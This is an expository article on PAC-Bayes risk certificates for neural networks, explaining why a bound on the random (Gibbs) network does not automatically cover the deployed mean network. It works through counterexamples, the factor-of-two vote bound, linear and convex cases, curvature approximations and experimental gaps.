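# Whether a certified stochastic neural network can stand in for the deployed deterministic one

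## What does a PAC-Bayes certificate for a neural network cover?

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theory is a branch of statistical learning theory, which studies how well a predictor trained on one set of examples will do on new ones. Its theorems give upper limits on a predictor's error rate that hold with a stated confidence and can be computed from the training data, without a separate test set. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, and McAllester, started the field in the late 1990s, and since 2017 it has supplied some of the tightest guarantees known for neural networks.

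However, the guarantee usually applies to a network that draws new weights at random for every prediction, whereas deployed networks use the same weights for every input. How useful the guarantee is for a fixed network depends on exactly what it states, which takes some definitions to explain.

### Risk and training error

A classifier takes an input, say an image of a handwritten digit, and returns a label. Its *risk* is its error rate on new examples from the same source as the training data. If each example is a pair $(x, y)$ from an unknown distribution, and $h_w(x)$ is the label that a network with weights $w$ gives to $x$, then the risk is

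$$R(w) = \Pr[h_w(x) \neq y].$$

For tasks other than classification, the risk is an expected loss instead of an error rate. We cannot observe the risk because we do not know the distribution, but we can observe the *training error* $\hat R(w)$, the share of the $n$ training examples that the network gets wrong.

For a network that someone picks before looking at the data, the two numbers are close. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the standard statement: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples,

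$$R(w) \le \hat R(w) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 55,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$, the square root is about 0.006. The argument fails for a trained network because training selects the weights by their fit to the data, and one network out of very many can have a low training error by luck. The classical fix is to require the limit to hold for all $M$ candidate networks at once, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. This works when there are few candidates. But a network with 471,000 32-bit weights has about $2^{15{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which makes the square root nearly 10 with 55,000 examples. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit gives no information and is called a *vacuous* bound.

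PAC-Bayes bounds replace $\ln M$ with a quantity that can be far smaller, but they do so by covering a probability distribution over weight settings instead of a single setting.

### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The bound involves two distributions over the weights. The *prior*, $P$, is a reference distribution that the experimenter fixes without using the data that go into the bound. The *posterior*, $Q$, is the distribution that training produces, and it may depend on those data in any way. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Bayes' rule need not connect the two distributions, as Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*. In most work on neural networks, both are Gaussian distributions in which each weight has its own mean and standard deviation and varies independently of the others.

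The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Writing $q$ and $p$ for the two densities, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a single Gaussian weight with posterior mean $\mu_Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$, and prior mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$, it works out as

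$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2} + \frac{(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^2}{\sigma_P^2} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2} - 1\right),$$

and for a whole network of independent weights these terms add up. Moving a weight's mean away from where the prior had it raises the total. So does making the posterior much narrower than the prior, and there is no ceiling: as $\sigma_Q$ shrinks to zero, the logarithm goes to infinity.

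### The random network, the mean network and the vote predictor

A distribution over weights does not by itself label anything. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compare three ways of getting a label out of it.

The *random network*, also called the stochastic predictor or Gibbs predictor, draws a fresh set of weights from the posterior for every input and returns the label those weights give. The *mean network* fixes its weights at the posterior mean. The *vote predictor* returns the class that networks drawn from the posterior predict most often. In practice, one approximates this vote by sampling a finite number of networks, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 100 in their experiments.

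A toy case shows that these are different predictors. Take a network with a single weight $w$. It multiplies its input by $w$ and answers "cat" if the product is below 1, "dog" if the product lies between 1 and 3, and "bird" if it is above 3. Let the posterior put probability 0.6 on $w = 0$ and 0.4 on $w = 5$, so that the average weight is 2. For the input $x = 1$:

| Predictor | Weight in use | Answer | Chance of error if the right label is "cat" |
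|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0 or 5, drawn afresh each time | "cat" 60% of the time, "bird" 40% | 0.4 |
| Mean network | 2 | always "dog" | 1 |
| Vote predictor | both, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | always "cat" | 0 |

Whenever the random network happens to draw $w = 5$, the three predictors give three different labels to the same input.

One could also draw a single network from the posterior and use it for all inputs. Such a *frozen draw* would always give the same answer for a given image, either "cat" or "bird", depending on which network was drawn.

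The risk of the random network is called the *Gibbs risk*, written $R(Q)$. Because the network draws new weights for every prediction, the Gibbs risk equals the average of $R(w)$ over the posterior. The standard theorems bound this average.

### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

Most certificates for neural networks rest on a theorem that goes back to Langford and Seeger in 2001. In the slightly sharper form that Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, gives, it runs as follows. Fix a prior $P$ and draw $n$ independent training examples (at least 8). Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

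$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat R(Q)$ is the training error of the random network, which is again an average over the posterior. The lower-case kl is the *binary KL divergence*, the KL divergence between two biased coins:

$$\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\,\big[\ln a - \ln b\big] + (1-a)\,\big[\ln(1-a) - \ln(1-b)\big].$$

The binary KL divergence measures how far apart two error rates are, and the same gap produces a larger divergence near zero. The divergence is 0.051 between error rates of 0 and 0.05, but only 0.005 between 0.45 and 0.50. A bound on the divergence therefore limits the risk much more tightly when the training error is low than when it is near 0.5.

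The KL divergence between posterior and prior largely determines the right-hand side of the bound. Maurer interprets it as the information gained in specialising from prior to posterior, which normally comes from the training sample. The more of this information the posterior contains, the weaker the bound. A network can still memorise random labels, where there is nothing to learn, but only with a posterior very far from the prior.

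Demanding more confidence loosens the bound only slightly. Making the permitted failure probability $\delta$ a thousand times smaller adds 6.9 to a numerator that, for neural networks, often runs into the thousands. The remaining term, $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, comes from the proof, and Maurer did not know whether it could be removed. The whole numerator is divided by $n$, so more data tightens the bound as long as the KL divergence does not grow in proportion to $n$.

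The confidence level refers to the draw of the training set. If many laboratories each collected their own $n$ examples and computed the bound, in the long run at most a fraction $\delta$ of the bounds would be false. The confidence level is not the probability that a particular network from the posterior is good or that a particular answer is right. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, the inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so a training algorithm can use the same examples to search for the posterior with the smallest bound without invalidating the result.

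### From the bound to a number

A *certificate* is the upper bound on $R(Q)$ obtained by solving the inequality for $R(Q)$. Alquier gives a typical example: with probability at least 0.99, the risk is at most 0.12.

1. Estimate the random network's training error. The exact value is an average over infinitely many networks, which nobody can compute, so one draws $m$ sets of weights from the posterior and takes the average of their training errors.
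2. Correct for sampling error. The $m$ draws may have come out better than the posterior deserves. With probability at least $1-\delta'$ over the draws, the binary KL divergence between the estimate and the true $\hat R(Q)$ is at most $\ln(2/\delta')/m$. One takes the largest training error that satisfies this.
3. Invert the binary KL. One puts the corrected training error into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and looks for the largest $R(Q)$ that still satisfies it. No simple formula exists, but a few steps of a numerical root-finder are enough.

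The certificate can fail because of an unlucky data set or an unlucky batch of weights, so it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta - \delta'$.

The best-known example comes from Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in the MNIST dataset. In their T-600 experiment, the network had one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, and there were 55,000 training images. They first trained it with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Then they put a Gaussian around the trained weights and used gradient descent again to adjust its means and standard deviations, this time to minimise a version of the bound.

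The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random weights from which training started. Those weights do not depend on the images, so the choice is valid. The prior's spread was chosen afterwards from a grid of values fixed in advance, which adds a small term to the numerator.

The resulting posterior had a KL divergence of 5144 from the prior. To estimate its training error they drew 150,000 sets of weights and set $\delta' = 0.01$; the correction for sampling moved the estimate by no more than 0.002, and the corrected value was 0.028. Dziugaite and Roy used an older form of the theorem, with $\ln(n/\delta)$ over $n-1$. For $\delta = 0.025$ that logarithm is 14.6, and the charge for the grid is roughly 12. The right-hand side is then

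$$\frac{5144 + 14.6 + 12}{54{,}999} \approx 0.094.$$

What remains is to find the error rate whose binary KL divergence from 0.028 is 0.094. Trying 0.15 gives 0.083, so the limit must lie higher. Trying 0.17 gives 0.103, which is too much. In between,

$$\mathrm{kl}(0.028\,\|\,0.161) = 0.028\ln\frac{0.028}{0.161} + 0.972\ln\frac{0.972}{0.839} \approx -0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094,$$

and 0.161 is the certificate that Dziugaite and Roy report. The inversion is worth the trouble. A common shortcut adds the square root of half the right-hand side to the training error, and here that would have given about 0.245.

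With probability at least 0.965 over the draw of the training images and the sampled weights, the random network mislabels at most 16.1% of new images from the same source. This bound is loose, since the random network's error on 10,000 test images was only about 3.4%. But it was informative for a network with more than eight times as many weights as training examples, and no one had computed an informative bound in that regime before. The bound also depended on the data having a pattern to learn, since training the same architecture on random labels raised the KL divergence to 201,131 and made the bound vacuous. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used priors trained on part of the data and reported a much tighter certificate of 0.0155 on the full ten-digit version of MNIST.

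### "(Not) Bounding the True Error"

Dziugaite and Roy took the basic recipe, including the correction for sampling, from Langford and Caruana's 2001 paper *(Not) Bounding the True Error*. Langford and Caruana wanted numerical limits on the error of neural networks at a time when every known bound was extremely loose, often allowing an error rate of 100%. They bound the error rate of a distribution over networks, which they construct by analysing one network. The title has "(Not)" in it because, as they explain in the introduction, they "do not bound the true error rate of a neural network".

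Their construction shows why it helps to certify a stochastic network. They trained a small network with two hidden units, then measured how much random noise each weight could take on its own before training accuracy fell by a fixed amount. Weights with little influence on the output could take a lot of noise. They then multiplied all the noise levels by a common factor, chosen so that adding noise to every weight at once reduced accuracy by the same fixed amount. That amount was 5 percentage points on a synthetic problem with 100 training examples and 1 point on the standard ADULT benchmark with 200.

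The bounds for these stochastic networks were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bounds for the deterministic networks at their centres. They were also informative, which Langford and Caruana note is hard to achieve with so few examples. They concede that the comparison is not quite fair, because a PAC-Bayes-kl bound can never exceed 1, while the older bound could reach 100 or more.

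The noise keeps the KL divergence down. T-600 has a KL divergence of 5144 over 471,000 weights, or about 0.011 per weight, so most of the weights must have a posterior that is almost the same as the prior, in spread as well as in mean. Making the posterior ten times narrower than the prior in every weight would make the random network behave more like a fixed one. But by the Gaussian formula above, that alone would contribute about 1.8 per weight, or some 850,000 in total, and with 55,000 examples the certificate would be worthless. As the noise goes to zero, the KL divergence goes to infinity, so one cannot get a certificate for a fixed network by treating it as a random network with no noise, at least with a Gaussian prior.

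A PAC-Bayes bound can certify a single deterministic predictor if the prior is discrete. If the prior gives a positive probability $P(f)$ to each predictor $f$ on a list, a posterior that always picks $f$ has a KL divergence of $-\ln P(f)$, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows in a remark on McAllester's theorem. For a list of $M$ equally probable predictors, this equals $\ln M$, the same term as in the classical bound. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes certificates of this kind, for posteriors that put all their probability on a single fixed predictor. But the usual certificate for a trained network uses Gaussians for both the prior and the posterior, and it covers only the stochastic network.

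### What people deploy

In ordinary use, a company or a hospital trains a network, stores one set of weights and runs every input through it without redrawing them. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient must get one consistent answer. A predictor that might change its verdict on a second run would erode trust and violate medical protocols. For this reason, the paper calls classical PAC-Bayes unusable in many practical situations. The complaint is common in the recent literature. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) notes that many practical settings call for a deterministic model. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) starts from the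 same gap between the Gibbs predictor in the theorem and the single network in use. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids noise on the weights and certifies the deployed network by other means.

The T-600 experiment illustrates the mismatch because it produced three different predictors. The first is the network trained by gradient descent, which is the one an engineer would ship. The second is the mean network, whose weights shifted somewhat while Dziugaite and Roy minimised the bound. The third is the random network, to which the figure of 0.161 applies. Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 networks from the posterior and found that none was nearer to its mean than the original trained network, with distances scaled by the posterior's spread. But this closeness in weights doesn't bound the trained network's error rate, because the theorem limits only the average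 error rate over the whole posterior. Dziugaite and Roy wrote that tighter control over the mean network's error would be interesting to have, and that going back from stochastic networks to deterministic ones "may require additional structure".

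## Does a bound on the random network imply a bound on the mean network?

A bound on the random network does not imply a bound on the mean network without further assumptions. Under a Gaussian posterior, any single network, including the mean network, has probability zero, so it could be wrong on every input without changing the average error that the certificate bounds. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) therefore uses another lemma to get from the distribution back to the trained network.

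Still, the mean network is not just any network. It sits at the centre of the posterior, and one might hope that it makes roughly the mistakes its neighbours make. An identity from Leblanc and Germain pins down what this hope requires. For a fixed classifier $h$, let $A$ be the random network's error rate on the inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and $B$ its error rate on the inputs that $h$ gets right. Then

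$$R(Q) = A\,R(h) + B\,(1 - R(h)), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(h) \le \frac{R(Q)}{A}.$$

If the random network fails on at least half of the inputs that $h$ gets wrong, the risk of $h$ is at most twice the Gibbs risk. If the random network is nearly always right where $h$ is wrong, $A$ is close to zero and the certificate gives no useful bound on the risk of $h$. $A$ was 0.4 for the mean network in the cat, dog and bird example, but it can be as low as zero.

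### Swapping two hidden units

Suppose a monitor must sound an alarm when a temperature is more than one degree above or below its target. Let $x$ be the deviation from the target. A network with two hidden units can do this perfectly. One unit computes $\max(0, x)$, which is positive only when the temperature is above target, and the other computes $\max(0, -x)$, which is positive only when it is below. The output is their sum, $|x|$, and the alarm sounds when this exceeds 1.

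First-layer weights of $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, both with output weights $(1, 1)$, give the same function because they differ only in the order of the hidden units. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) states the general rule that reordering the hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every input.

Now let the posterior put probability one half on each ordering. Every draw is a perfect monitor, so the Gibbs risk is zero. But the first-layer weights average to $(0, 0)$, so the mean network outputs 0 at any temperature and never sounds the alarm. If 30% of readings call for an alarm, its risk is 30%, and if all of them do, its risk is 100%. The random network is right on all of those readings, so $A = 0$.

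A posterior on just two points has an infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, but two narrow Gaussians around the points would do almost as well and have a finite one. In fact, if the prior treats the two units alike and the Gaussians barely overlap, the KL divergence is lower by $\ln 2$ than for a single Gaussian around one ordering. The posterior with the useless mean gets the slightly better certificate. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, derive the general form of this saving, which they call the invariance gap. A layer of $m$ hidden units has $m!$ orderings, so the saving can reach $\ln(m!)$. For 600 units that is about 3,242, a large amount next to the total of 5144 in the T-600 experiment. (Dziugaite and Roy could not have used it, because their prior was centred on one particular set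 of initial weights and so did not treat the units alike.)

An exact Bayesian posterior is symmetric under reordering of the hidden units in a layer whenever the prior is, because reordering them doesn't change the likelihood. All hidden units in a layer then have the same mean weights, so a network with one hidden layer that uses these means behaves like a network with a single hidden unit. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) covers a wider class of "singular" models, in which different weights can give the same function. The best weights in these models form a set instead of a single point, and the posterior mean generally lies outside that set.

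Most neural network certificates avoid this problem because they use a Gaussian posterior with a single peak. Kurle and colleagues point out that such a posterior cannot represent the many equivalent orderings well. In practice, training settles near one of them. However, a single peak is not enough to make the mean network safe.

### A Gaussian posterior with a bad mean

Consider a classifier with $d$ weights that answers "yes" when the squared length of its weight vector exceeds $d/2$:

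$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2 > d/2.$$

To make the rule look more like a network, let each input be a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The network multiplies each number by its weight, squares the results and adds them up. Squaring removes the inputs' signs, so the rule is the same. Suppose "yes" is always the right answer.

Let the posterior be a standard normal distribution for each of $d = 100$ independent weights. Each squared weight averages 1, so the squared length of the weight vector averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The Gibbs risk is the probability that the squared length is 50 or below, which is about 7 in a million. The mean network has all its weights at zero, so its squared length is 0, it always answers "no", and its risk is 100%.

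If the prior is the same standard normal distribution, the KL divergence is zero, and with 55,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$ the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is about 0.0002. The random network therefore has a valid guarantee of at most 0.02% error, even though the mean network is always wrong. Conversely, if "no" were always the right answer, the mean network would be perfect and the random network would almost never be right.

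The reason is that a Gaussian in many dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but there is so little volume near the mean that almost all draws land in a thin shell around it. With 100 weights, the shell has a radius of about 10 standard deviations and a thickness of less than one. With the 471,000 weights of T-600, the radius is about 686. This is also why Dziugaite and Roy's 10,000 draws all lay further from the mean than the original trained network did. The random network practically never uses weights close to the mean, so its error rate gives no direct evidence about how those weights perform.

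Neither counterexample closely resembles a trained image classifier, where weights near the mean usually perform well because gradient descent found that region. The counterexamples rule out a general theorem, but they don't show how large the gap between the random and mean networks is in ordinary cases. A bound on the mean network has to use a property of the network, the loss or the posterior that the counterexamples lack.

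### The vote predictor has at most twice the Gibbs risk

For the vote predictor, no such property is needed. Fix an input and let $p$ be the probability that a network drawn from the posterior mislabels it. If the vote is wrong, some wrong class is at least as popular as the right one. The two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the right class has at most half of the votes, and $p \ge 1/2$. The vote's error on this input is either 0 or 1, and in both cases it is at most $2p$. Averaging over inputs gives

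$$R(\text{vote}) \le 2R(Q).$$

Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, call this a folk theorem and prove it in one sentence. The random network errs with probability at least 1/2 on the inputs the vote gets wrong, so $A \ge 1/2$ in the identity above. This step adds no further chance of failure, so doubling a certificate for the random network gives one for the vote at the same confidence level. For T-600, 0.161 becomes 0.322, and the certificate of 0.0155 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained becomes 0.031.

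Strictly, the factor of two applies to the vote of infinitely many networks. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) derives it from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean $p$ reaches 1/2 with probability at most $2p$. The same inequality covers a vote among, say, 100 networks drawn afresh for each input, because the share that are wrong has mean $p$ and the vote can fail only if that share is at least one half. If someone draws the 100 networks once and reuses them for every input, the bound of $2p$ holds on average over possible sets of 100, but not necessarily for the set drawn.

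The factor of two is sometimes necessary. Suppose 51% of draws mislabel one tenth of the inputs and every draw is right on the rest. The Gibbs risk is 5.1% and the vote's risk is 10%. More often, voting helps. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, describe the opposite extreme, in which slightly less than half of the voters are wrong on every input. The Gibbs risk is then almost 50%, but the vote is perfect. For two classes and a Gibbs risk below one half, they prove a sharper limit known as the C-bound,

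$$R(\text{vote}) \le 1 - \frac{(1-2R(Q))^2}{1-2D},$$

where $D$ is the probability that two independent draws disagree on a new input. If 30% of draws err on every input, $D$ is 0.42 and the C-bound is exactly zero, while doubling the Gibbs risk would only give 60%.

None of this covers the mean network in general. The vote is perfect in both counterexamples. All draws agree in the alarm monitor, and nearly all answer "yes" in the Gaussian case. A guarantee can therefore hold for the vote but not for the mean network.

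### Linear classifiers

The mean and the vote coincide for one important family, linear classifiers with Gaussian weights. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$, a weighted sum of features of the input, and returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* (2018) shows that when the weights follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the score for any input follows a one-dimensional Gaussian, centred on the mean classifier's score $\mu \cdot \phi(x)$ with variance $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$.

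A Gaussian centred on a positive number has more than half of its probability above zero. Whichever label the mean classifier returns, more than half of the draws return it too, so the mean classifier is the vote, and

$$R(\mu) \le 2R(Q).$$

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes the coincidence for Gaussians with equal spread in all directions. One can also see it by pairing each weight vector $w$ with its equally likely mirror image $2\mu - w$, as Langford and Shawe-Taylor do for a related distribution. The two scores average to the mean's score, so they cannot both have the opposite sign to it.

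The factor of two shrinks as the mean classifier's mistakes move further from the decision boundary. If the mean classifier is wrong on an input by 0.1 standard deviations of the score, 54% of the random network's draws are wrong on it too. At two standard deviations, 98% are. If every mistake is by at least one standard deviation, the mean classifier's risk is at most 1.19 times the Gibbs risk.

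With more than two classes and Gaussian scores, the mean network can differ from the vote, for example if two rival classes have noisy scores and split the draws between them. The factor of two still holds, because when the mean network scores a wrong class above the right one, at least half of the draws do the same, and all of those draws are errors.

The features may come from a neural network, so the inequality also covers a network with fixed hidden layers and Gaussian noise only on the output layer. For the certificate on the random network to be valid, the hidden layers should then have been trained on data not used in the bound. A similar bound holds even if the posterior is not symmetric. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) considers two-class linear classifiers with any log-concave posterior, meaning one whose log density is concave.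 This includes Gaussians restricted to a convex region. By a theorem from convex geometry, any plane that cuts such a distribution leaves at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the probability on the side that contains the mean. So whenever the mean classifier makes a mistake, at least 37% of the draws make it too, and the mean classifier's risk is at most $e \approx 2.72$ times the Gibbs risk.

Both counterexamples use posteriors that are symmetric about their means, which would be harmless for linear classifiers. The problem arises because both networks are nonlinear in their weights. The alarm monitor passes its first-layer weights through a nonlinearity, and the classifier in the Gaussian case squares its weights.

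### Losses that are convex in the weights

A different route avoids even the factor of two, at the price of changing the loss. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality then tells us that the value at the average is at most the average of the values. If the loss $L(w)$ on an example is convex in the weights,

$$L(\mu) \le \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L(w)].$$

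For this loss, the mean predictor's risk on new examples is at most the Gibbs risk, so any upper bound on the Gibbs risk also bounds the mean predictor's risk. Lemire Paquin and colleagues call this perhaps the simplest form of derandomisation. For instance, suppose a model predicts $wx$, the loss is squared error, and the right answer for $x = 1$ is 1. If $w$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability, every draw has a loss of 1, but the mean weight is 1, which gives a loss of 0.

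Linear models with squared error or with the logarithmic loss (minus the log of the probability given to the right label) satisfy the condition. When a two-class predictor mislabels an example, it gives the right label a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss on that example is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Its error rate is therefore at most its average log loss divided by 0.69. If a certificate showed that the Gibbs log loss of a two-class linear model is at most 0.07, the mean model's log loss would also be at most 0.07, and it would mislabel at most about 10% of new inputs.

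The PAC-Bayes-kl bound requires losses between 0 and 1, but a convex function that stays in that range over the whole weight space must be constant. A Gaussian posterior covers the whole space, so a bound for a non-constant convex loss requires a theorem for unbounded losses, such as the one Lemire Paquin and colleagues use.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights because the network multiplies weights together. The smallest example has one weight in each of two layers, outputs $w_1 w_2$ for the input 1, and should output 1. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give zero squared error, but halfway between them, at $(0, 0)$, the error is 1. In larger networks, swapping hidden units also gives different weights with the same error. If the loss were convex, the average of the two orderings would be at least as good as either, but the alarm monitor shows that it can be far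 worse.

### The curvature approximation

Without convexity, the gap between the random network and its mean can have either sign. If the noise is small and the loss is smooth, a Taylor expansion estimates it. Write a draw as $\mu + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight and no correlation between weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the mean and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then

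$$L(\mu + \varepsilon) \approx L(\mu) + g^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon.$$

On averaging over the noise, the middle term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. In the last term, the products $\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j$ average to zero for $i \neq j$ and to $\sigma^2$ for $i = j$, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\mu+\varepsilon)] - L(\mu) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

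The gap is half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian. If each weight has its own variance $\sigma_i^2$, the gap is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 H_{ii}$.

The two-weight network is a convenient check on the estimate because its gap can be calculated exactly. Its loss is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. At the mean $(1, 1)$, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 2, so the trace is 4 and the estimate is $2\sigma^2$. The exact gap is $2\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$.

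| Noise per weight ($\sigma$) | Estimated gap | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0201 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

At a minimum of the loss the trace cannot be negative, so by the formula the mean does at least as well as the random predictor when the noise is small. This is the usual reason to expect a trained network to do better than noisy copies of itself, and to expect the difference to be small where the loss is flat. But the argument assumes that the mean is near a minimum. The loss $(w^2 - 1)^2$ has minima at $-1$ and $1$ and a local maximum at 0, where its second derivative is $-4$. If the posterior is centred on 0 with $\sigma = 0.1$, the random predictor's loss is about 0.02 lower than the mean's.

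The formula is reliable only if the curvature stays roughly constant over the distance that the noise covers. In a big network this distance can be long even if the noise on each weight is small, because it grows with the square root of the number of weights. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 471,000 weights, a typical draw is about 69 units from the mean. Hidden units of the form $\max(0, z)$ also add kinks at which the Hessian does not exist. Subtracting even a good estimate of the gap from a certificate does not give another certificate, because nothing bounds the terms that the expansion drops. The formula also requires the Hessian of the expected loss on new data, which can only be estimated from a sample. Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace the expansion with an exact penalty term and prove bounds on it under extra smoothness conditions.

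The certificates in the previous section concern the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The formula does not work for this loss. As the weights change, the loss on each example is constant except where the predicted label switches between right and wrong, where it jumps. The Hessian of the training error is therefore zero wherever it exists, so the formula gives a gap of zero however much error the noise adds.

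Averaging over a continuous distribution of inputs smooths out the jumps, so the true risk may have a useful second derivative, but it may instead have a kink at its minimum. Suppose $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the right label is the sign of $x$, and the classifier compares $x$ with a threshold $w$. For thresholds in that range the risk is $|w|/2$, which has a kink at the best threshold, $w = 0$. A Gaussian posterior centred there with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a Gibbs risk of about 4%, while the mean classifier makes no errors. This gap shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, rather than $\sigma^2$ as it would if the risk were smooth at the minimum.

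### Averaged predictions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, the study of the singular models mentioned above, has a formula that seems to answer this section's question. It compares the Gibbs and Bayes generalisation losses of a Bayesian posterior, both measured with the log loss and averaged over new examples. Write $p_w$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the right label of a new example. For each example, the Gibbs loss is the posterior average of $-\ln p_w$, and the Bayes loss is minus the logarithm of the posterior average of $p_w$. By Jensen's inequality, the Bayes loss is at most the Gibbs loss.

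Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, gives an expansion of each loss for large $n$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Gibbs loss}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{Bayes loss}] = \frac{\nu}{n\beta} + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The expectation is over training sets of size $n$. The posterior raises the likelihood to the power $\beta$, the inverse temperature, which is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. The constant $\nu$, the *singular fluctuation*, reflects how much the log probabilities vary between draws from the posterior. To leading order, the whole gap is half the variance of $\ln p_w$ across draws, averaged over the training examples. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) restates the expansions under conditions that allow singular models,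 even when no setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution.

A *regular* model has a single best setting of the weights, and the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. If the model has $d$ weights and can reproduce the true distribution, $\nu = d/2$. With 100 weights, 10,000 examples and $\beta = 1$, the gap is 0.005. The curvature formula gives the same number for the gap between the Gibbs loss and the loss of the mean. This is because the posterior's covariance is close to the inverse of the Hessian divided by $n$, so half the trace of their product is $d/(2n)$. In this case, then, averaging the weights and averaging the predictions lead to the same loss at this order.

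For neural networks, the averaged prediction can differ completely from the prediction of the network with averaged weights. "Bayes" in this theory always refers to the averaged prediction, which is related to the vote predictor and requires running many networks, not to a single network with averaged weights. In the alarm monitor, both orderings give every label the same probability, so the variance between draws is zero and the Gibbs and Bayes losses are equal. Yet the network with averaged weights never sounds the alarm.

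## How far apart are their error rates in experiments?

On small image datasets, the random network's error rate ranges from about the same as the mean network's to over five percentage points higher. The gap depends mainly on how much noise the posterior puts on the weights, which depends on the prior and the training objective.

The published numbers need careful reading because a paper may report several differences that look alike. For one network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained on MNIST, the certificate was 31.6%. On test images, the random network got 9.2% wrong and the mean network got 5.6% wrong. A network of the same architecture that they trained separately, in the ordinary way, got 1.5% wrong.

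Replacing the random network with its own mean therefore removes 3.6 points of error. The separately trained network's error is 7.7 points lower than the random network's, but 4.1 of those points arise because the mean network is itself worse than an ordinary network. The gap between the 31.6% bound and the random network's 9.2% error measures only how loose the bound is and doesn't involve the mean network.

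### Noise around a trained network

Langford and Caruana centred their noise on the trained weights, so they compared a random network directly with its mean. In their synthetic problem, only one of 25 inputs carried any information about the label, and even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 16% of the time. Noise that lowered accuracy by 5 points on the training data lowered it by less on a large test set, which surprised them. On ADULT, the noise lowered accuracy by about half a point on the test data and 1 point on the training data.

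Dziugaite and Roy found a similar pattern in larger networks, using a different comparison. They tested six architectures, with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, on their two-class version of MNIST. The networks trained by stochastic gradient descent had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%, and the stochastic networks had 3.2% to 3.5%. The difference for each architecture was 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points, and it hardly changed with network size. The difference is real, since sampling error with 10,000 test images is only about 0.2 points.

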